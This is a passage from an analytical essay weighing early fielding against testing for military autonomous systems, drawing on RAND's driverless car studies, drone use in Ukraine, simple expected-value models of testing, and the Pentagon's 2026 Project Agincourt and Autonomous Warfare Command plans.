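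However, he presents that delay as a failure to adapt and doesn't blame testing. He sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and the time people take to authorise and oversee missions. An army that abolished testing would still face the other seven, so only the part of a delay that would disappear if nobody asked for evidence should be attributed to waiting for it. Even the F-16, which air forces had flown for decades, took 15 months to reach Ukraine after the United States agreed to its transfer, and Ukrainian pilots needed several more months before they could fly it consistently.

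Critics also argue that systems improve faster in service than in testing. Some American drones did badly in Ukraine at first, and according to Steckler, the firms that succeeded did so by developing and testing at the front and designing for mass production.

Steckler's own unit had the opposite experience. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone that was slow to launch and couldn't fly in weather the Apache could handle. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war. But officers had few ways to report the problem and earned promotion by reporting success, so the Army kept the pairing until 2025. It named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for persisting with the idea. The Army learned very little from a decade of using the Shadow, because use improves a system only if somebody records the failures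 and is free to report them.

The last part of the objection is that an opponent won't wait. Steckler agrees that a major war may leave no time to catch up, and expects what a military has already built, tested and trained on to matter far more than what it can improvise during the fighting. That is a reason to hurry, but the work he wants finished before the war includes testing. Early fielding also gives the opponent longer to study the system, and China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms.

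### RAND's calculation for driverless cars

In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety agency, said that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before, and asked how many more might die while the country waited for perfect self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes him and describes how Nidhi Kalra and David Groves set out to answer his question.

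Kalra and Groves's report, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), compares two policies for driverless cars. The first lets people buy the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the second makes people wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves compared 500 scenarios that differ in how the cars are introduced, adopted and improved, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*.

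Releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the scenarios in the short term. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths. At best, deaths were about equal under the two policies, and at worst, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* puts the number of lives that early release could save at thousands over 15 years and hundreds of thousands over 30.

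*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a simple model in which the user supplies every input: how much people would drive without automated cars, how the safety of ordinary cars will change, when and how far automated cars will spread, and whether they will make people travel more. The user also specifies how safe automated cars are at first, how safe they become, and whether older ones can be upgraded. The model then calculates the deaths each year with and without automated cars.

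If automated cars drove a fifth of all miles and were 10% safer than people, they would prevent roughly 700 of those 35,200 deaths a year. If they were 90% safer, they would prevent roughly 6,300. Slightly safer cars save few lives by themselves, so releasing them early saves many more lives than waiting only if it makes much safer cars common sooner.

### Which assumptions an army can borrow

Kalra and Groves's early policy is to release a car that is 10% safer than a human driver, which requires knowing that it is. Kalra and Paddock had shown a year earlier that test-driving alone can't establish this for deaths and injuries before release. Kalra and Groves's result applies to a car that is slightly safer than human drivers, and applies much less to one that only might be.

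The argument that waiting leaves human drivers in danger also applies to military trucks in wartime. Suppose ambushes kill ten truck drivers a year and accidents kill one. Trucks with nobody on board could save all 11, even if they crashed twice as often as soldiers do, provided that the crashes hurt nobody else. In peacetime there are no ambushes, so waiting leads to far fewer deaths. An army that expects to need driverless trucks in a war should therefore do as much testing as possible before the war starts.

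Driverless cars improve through use, but this applies only partly to army trucks. A large fleet of cars can report back every day for decades, while an army's small fleet reports much less and can lose recordings when the enemy destroys a truck. Army trucks also face an enemy who studies them, unlike the cars in RAND's analysis. The largest savings RAND estimates take 30 years to build up, but the US Army began retiring the automated trucks at Fort Polk after about three.

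The hardest assumption to transfer from driverless cars to driverless army trucks is that all deaths can be added together. Road users share both the risks and the benefits of driverless cars. A villager living beside a supply route shares the risk from an army truck but gains nothing when fewer foreign soldiers die, and nobody has asked for the villager's consent. If an army adds the deaths together, it can justify a truck that saves five soldiers and kills four villagers. The limit on harm to bystanders therefore has to stay separate from the count of soldiers saved.

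For some systems, the bystanders at risk could be whole countries. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* warns that over-eager adoption could put systems that can't grasp context in the hands of people who don't fully understand how those systems fail, and lead to unintended escalation.

### When an early failure sets the work back

The trucks in a fleet share software, so if an army fields a hundred of them early, the same fault may appear in all of them where the army needs them. The Washington research institute CNAS (2025) warns that groups of autonomous systems can also have vulnerabilities that don't appear when testers try one machine alone.

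An early accident can also delay the better system that was supposed to follow. In a hypothetical case, convoys lose 12 soldiers a year. Today's automated trucks would prevent 10% of those deaths, and a version due in two years would prevent half. Fielding today's trucks saves 2.4 lives over the two years. But suppose a bad accident soon after fielding leads the army to withdraw them and puts back the better version by three years. That costs 18 lives. Early fielding is worth the risk only if the chance of such an accident is below

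$$\frac{2.4}{2.4 + 18} \approx 12\%.$$

If experience with the early trucks brings the better version forward by a year, early fielding saves 7.2 lives instead of 2.4, and the acceptable risk rises to 29%. The case for early fielding therefore depends heavily on the critics' claim that it speeds improvement, and on measures that make an accident less likely, such as starting on closed roads.

There are past examples of haste, but none allows a clean comparison. In 2012, the Navy responded to an urgent request by awarding a contract for the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter. It flew a year later but wasn't ready for operations until 2019. A few accidents in 2020 grounded the whole fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give up the aircraft. The accidents came after six years of development and testing, so the Fire Scout is poor evidence that more testing would have helped.

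The B-29 bomber is a better warning because American factories began building it before testing was complete and, according to Steckler, engine problems destroyed more of the aircraft than the enemy did. He also mentions the M-16 rifle, which the military rushed to Vietnam and which often failed the marines who used it. But we can't know how either war would have gone with a later, more reliable weapon, and a commander in 1944 might have preferred a B-29 with bad engines to no B-29 at all.

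It also matters whether a system fails in testing or in service. THAAD, a missile defence system, went through years of failed tests in the 1990s, which its manufacturer attributed to rushed development and poor quality control. It could recover partly because nobody was relying on it yet. The Army fielded it in 2008, and it now protects American forces in the Middle East.

### What jamming did in Ukraine

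Rather than wait, Ukraine has cut the time it takes to test and approve an uncrewed system from an average of one to two years before 2022 to as little as two weeks, Steckler reports. A Ukrainian soldier told him that failures at the front didn't worry the troops: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

Jamming created much of the demand for autonomy there. Developers added terminal guidance, which lets a drone that has lost its radio link keep flying towards a target the pilot has selected. They also added navigation by camera or motion sensors for places where satellite signals are unreliable.

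Ukrainians responded to jamming with autonomy, but also by strengthening human control. A growing number of their drones, like the Zmiy ground robot, trail an optical fibre that connects them to their operator. One of these drones, from the Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British partner, won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten ahead of the runner-up.

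There was also evidence that the autonomy worked, at least for navigation. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, although their strikes remained imprecise. A difference this large is easy to detect. If drones normally reach their targets 20% of the time, the chance that six or more out of ten will do so is below 1%. A busy unit could learn within days whether a \$300 guidance module was worth having.

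Jamming probably led units to try autonomous navigation, and heavy use gave them reason to keep it. This is an inference from how the technology spread, because the units that adopted it weren't following a published standard. The steps were also small, and even in a war for survival Ukraine has kept people in jobs that software does worse. Every uncrewed system in Ukraine still needs at least one pilot, according to Steckler, and the country trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, which makes the \$300 modules, called the state of drone swarming "overstated".

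It is hard to find out in combat why something failed. When a drone disappears, its unit may not know whether the enemy jammed it, shot it down or fooled its software. If the share of drones that arrive rose from 40% to 60% in the month new software came in, but the enemy also moved its jammers elsewhere that month, the software might have contributed nothing. One analyst estimates that at least 80% of a drone mission's success depends on the pilot's skill, so if the best pilots get a new drone first, it will look better than it is. A unit could avoid much of this confusion by flying the old and new versions on the same days, with the same pilots.

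Combat can also reveal a weakness too late. The Switchblade, an American attack drone, struggled against Ukrainian front-line jamming because its initial tests hadn't prepared it for such conditions. Each one costs about \$100,000, whereas most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than \$1,000, so troops can't discard a faulty Switchblade as readily.

### Faster evidence or less evidence

People who want to move faster often argue that armies should gather evidence sooner and that they should ask for less of it, as though these were the same claim. A simple calculation shows how they differ.

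Let $\pi$ be the probability that a new truck is good enough, $b$ the number of lives it would save each month if it is, and $t$ the length of the next test in months. Let $L$ be the number of people a bad truck would kill before the army noticed and withdrew it. If the test gives the right answer, the army should run it before fielding the truck when

$$(1-\pi)L > \pi b t.$$

A test is worth waiting for if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. Suppose a truck is 80% likely to be good and, if good, would save one life a month. Delaying it three months for a test would lose 2.4 lives on average. The test isn't worth the wait if a bad truck would kill five people, because it would prevent only one death on average, but it is worth the wait if a bad truck would kill 20, because it would then prevent four.

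If engineers shorten the same test to one month, waiting loses only 0.8 lives, so the test is worth running in both cases. Faster testing is therefore a reason to ask for more evidence. A buyer who speeds up testing and then lowers the standard loses part of the benefit.

In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74% to the staff of its operational testing office and 80% to its budget. Two former heads of the office argued that the forces might end up with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". Cuts that deep could speed up approvals by reducing the amount of testing, but they seem unlikely to speed up the tests themselves.

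Steckler wants testing "modernized, not eliminated", with staff who specialise in fooling autonomous systems, more simulation, and ranges where units can routinely fly and crash drones. He would also let soldiers report failing equipment anonymously. These changes would cost money, but they would shorten $t$ or make the test more reliable.

An army can also reduce $L$ by fitting a data recorder, limiting how many trucks go out at first and setting a rule for putting soldiers back in the cab. These measures reduce the harm a bad truck can do before anyone stops it, so the army can justify fielding the truck sooner. A reversible first step may therefore be faster than a long series of tests intended to settle everything in advance.

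Staging is easiest to reconcile with speed when a machine is cheap, recoverable and unarmed, because $L$ is then close to zero. The same reasoning can lead to different conclusions for two functions of the same machine.

| System and function | What a failure costs | Sensible approach |
|---|---|---|
| Small scouting drone that navigates without satellite signals | A cheap drone | Field it and learn from use |
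| Supply robot on a track closed to civilians | A recovery trip | Field a few early, with a limit on strandings |
| Attack drone that continues to a target its pilot chose | Usually a wasted drone, sometimes a strike on the wrong thing | Short trials without a warhead, then limited use |
| The same drone choosing its own target | Possibly the lives of civilians or friendly troops | Raise autonomy in steps, even if that is slow |
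| Heavy driverless truck among civilians | Possibly several lives | Raise autonomy in steps |
| Automatic defence of a city against missiles | Friendly aircraft if it errs, the city if it is late | Test intensively before a war |

The last case is the hardest, because both delay and error can be disastrous. Steckler thinks full autonomy can save lives when a missile is heading for a population centre. The Patriot's record in 2003 is a reason to want strong evidence first, but an army under attack might reasonably switch the system on without that evidence.

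### Project Agincourt

The Pentagon now says evidence will decide which autonomous systems it buys in quantity. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to speed up the adoption of robots and drones across the forces. Military Times reported that systems would be tested in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. Hegseth said Ukraine showed the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*.

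Owen West, on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, lead Project Agincourt, the one-year effort to prepare the command. The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role* quotes their letter of 19 October: "Urgency does not excuse imprecision." In the letter, they promised that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts. New systems would "not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk.

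The better of the two claims is that an army that followed the letter would gather evidence faster. But the letter is about how many machines to buy, and an exercise that justifies buying 5,000 drones doesn't necessarily justify giving them more autonomy. Competitions also rank entrants without showing that any of them is good enough. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that Vector, a start-up, came fourth among the long-range strike finalists in the second phase of Drone Dominance, a place that brings an award to build 5,000 drones. Fourth place may well be good enough, depending on the scores and on what the drones had to do.

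MeriTalk noted that the letter gave no date for the start of operational testing. By contrast, Army guidance of 1 October calls for faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, breaching systems and other equipment by fiscal 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) lists more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, 100 uncrewed vessels and 24,000 counter-drone systems sent to American forces in the Middle East this year. These systems could produce a good deal of combat evidence if the units that receive them record what happens to them.

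Who would judge that evidence is also undecided. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would create a similar command with authority to run its own operational tests. That would put the testers close to the users and probably save time. But it would also let an organisation whose purpose is to expand autonomy evaluate its own work, and the Shadow's history is a reason for someone outside the command to see the results.

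Money is the more immediate problem. The Pentagon requested \$54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group in fiscal 2027, up from \$225 million, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that the command's start-up funds were to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but that the bill's passage was in doubt. In November the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the \$350 billion bill "is not going to happen", though a version with about \$100 billion for defence might, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. By early December, support for the command in the annual defence bill also looked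 weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, West and Strasiser's memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial capability. The services were to receive instructions on robotics careers by 4 December, talks with Congress about the command's powers are due by the end of that month, and the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. If Congress doesn't legislate, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. None of the milestones Vincent lists depends on a test result.
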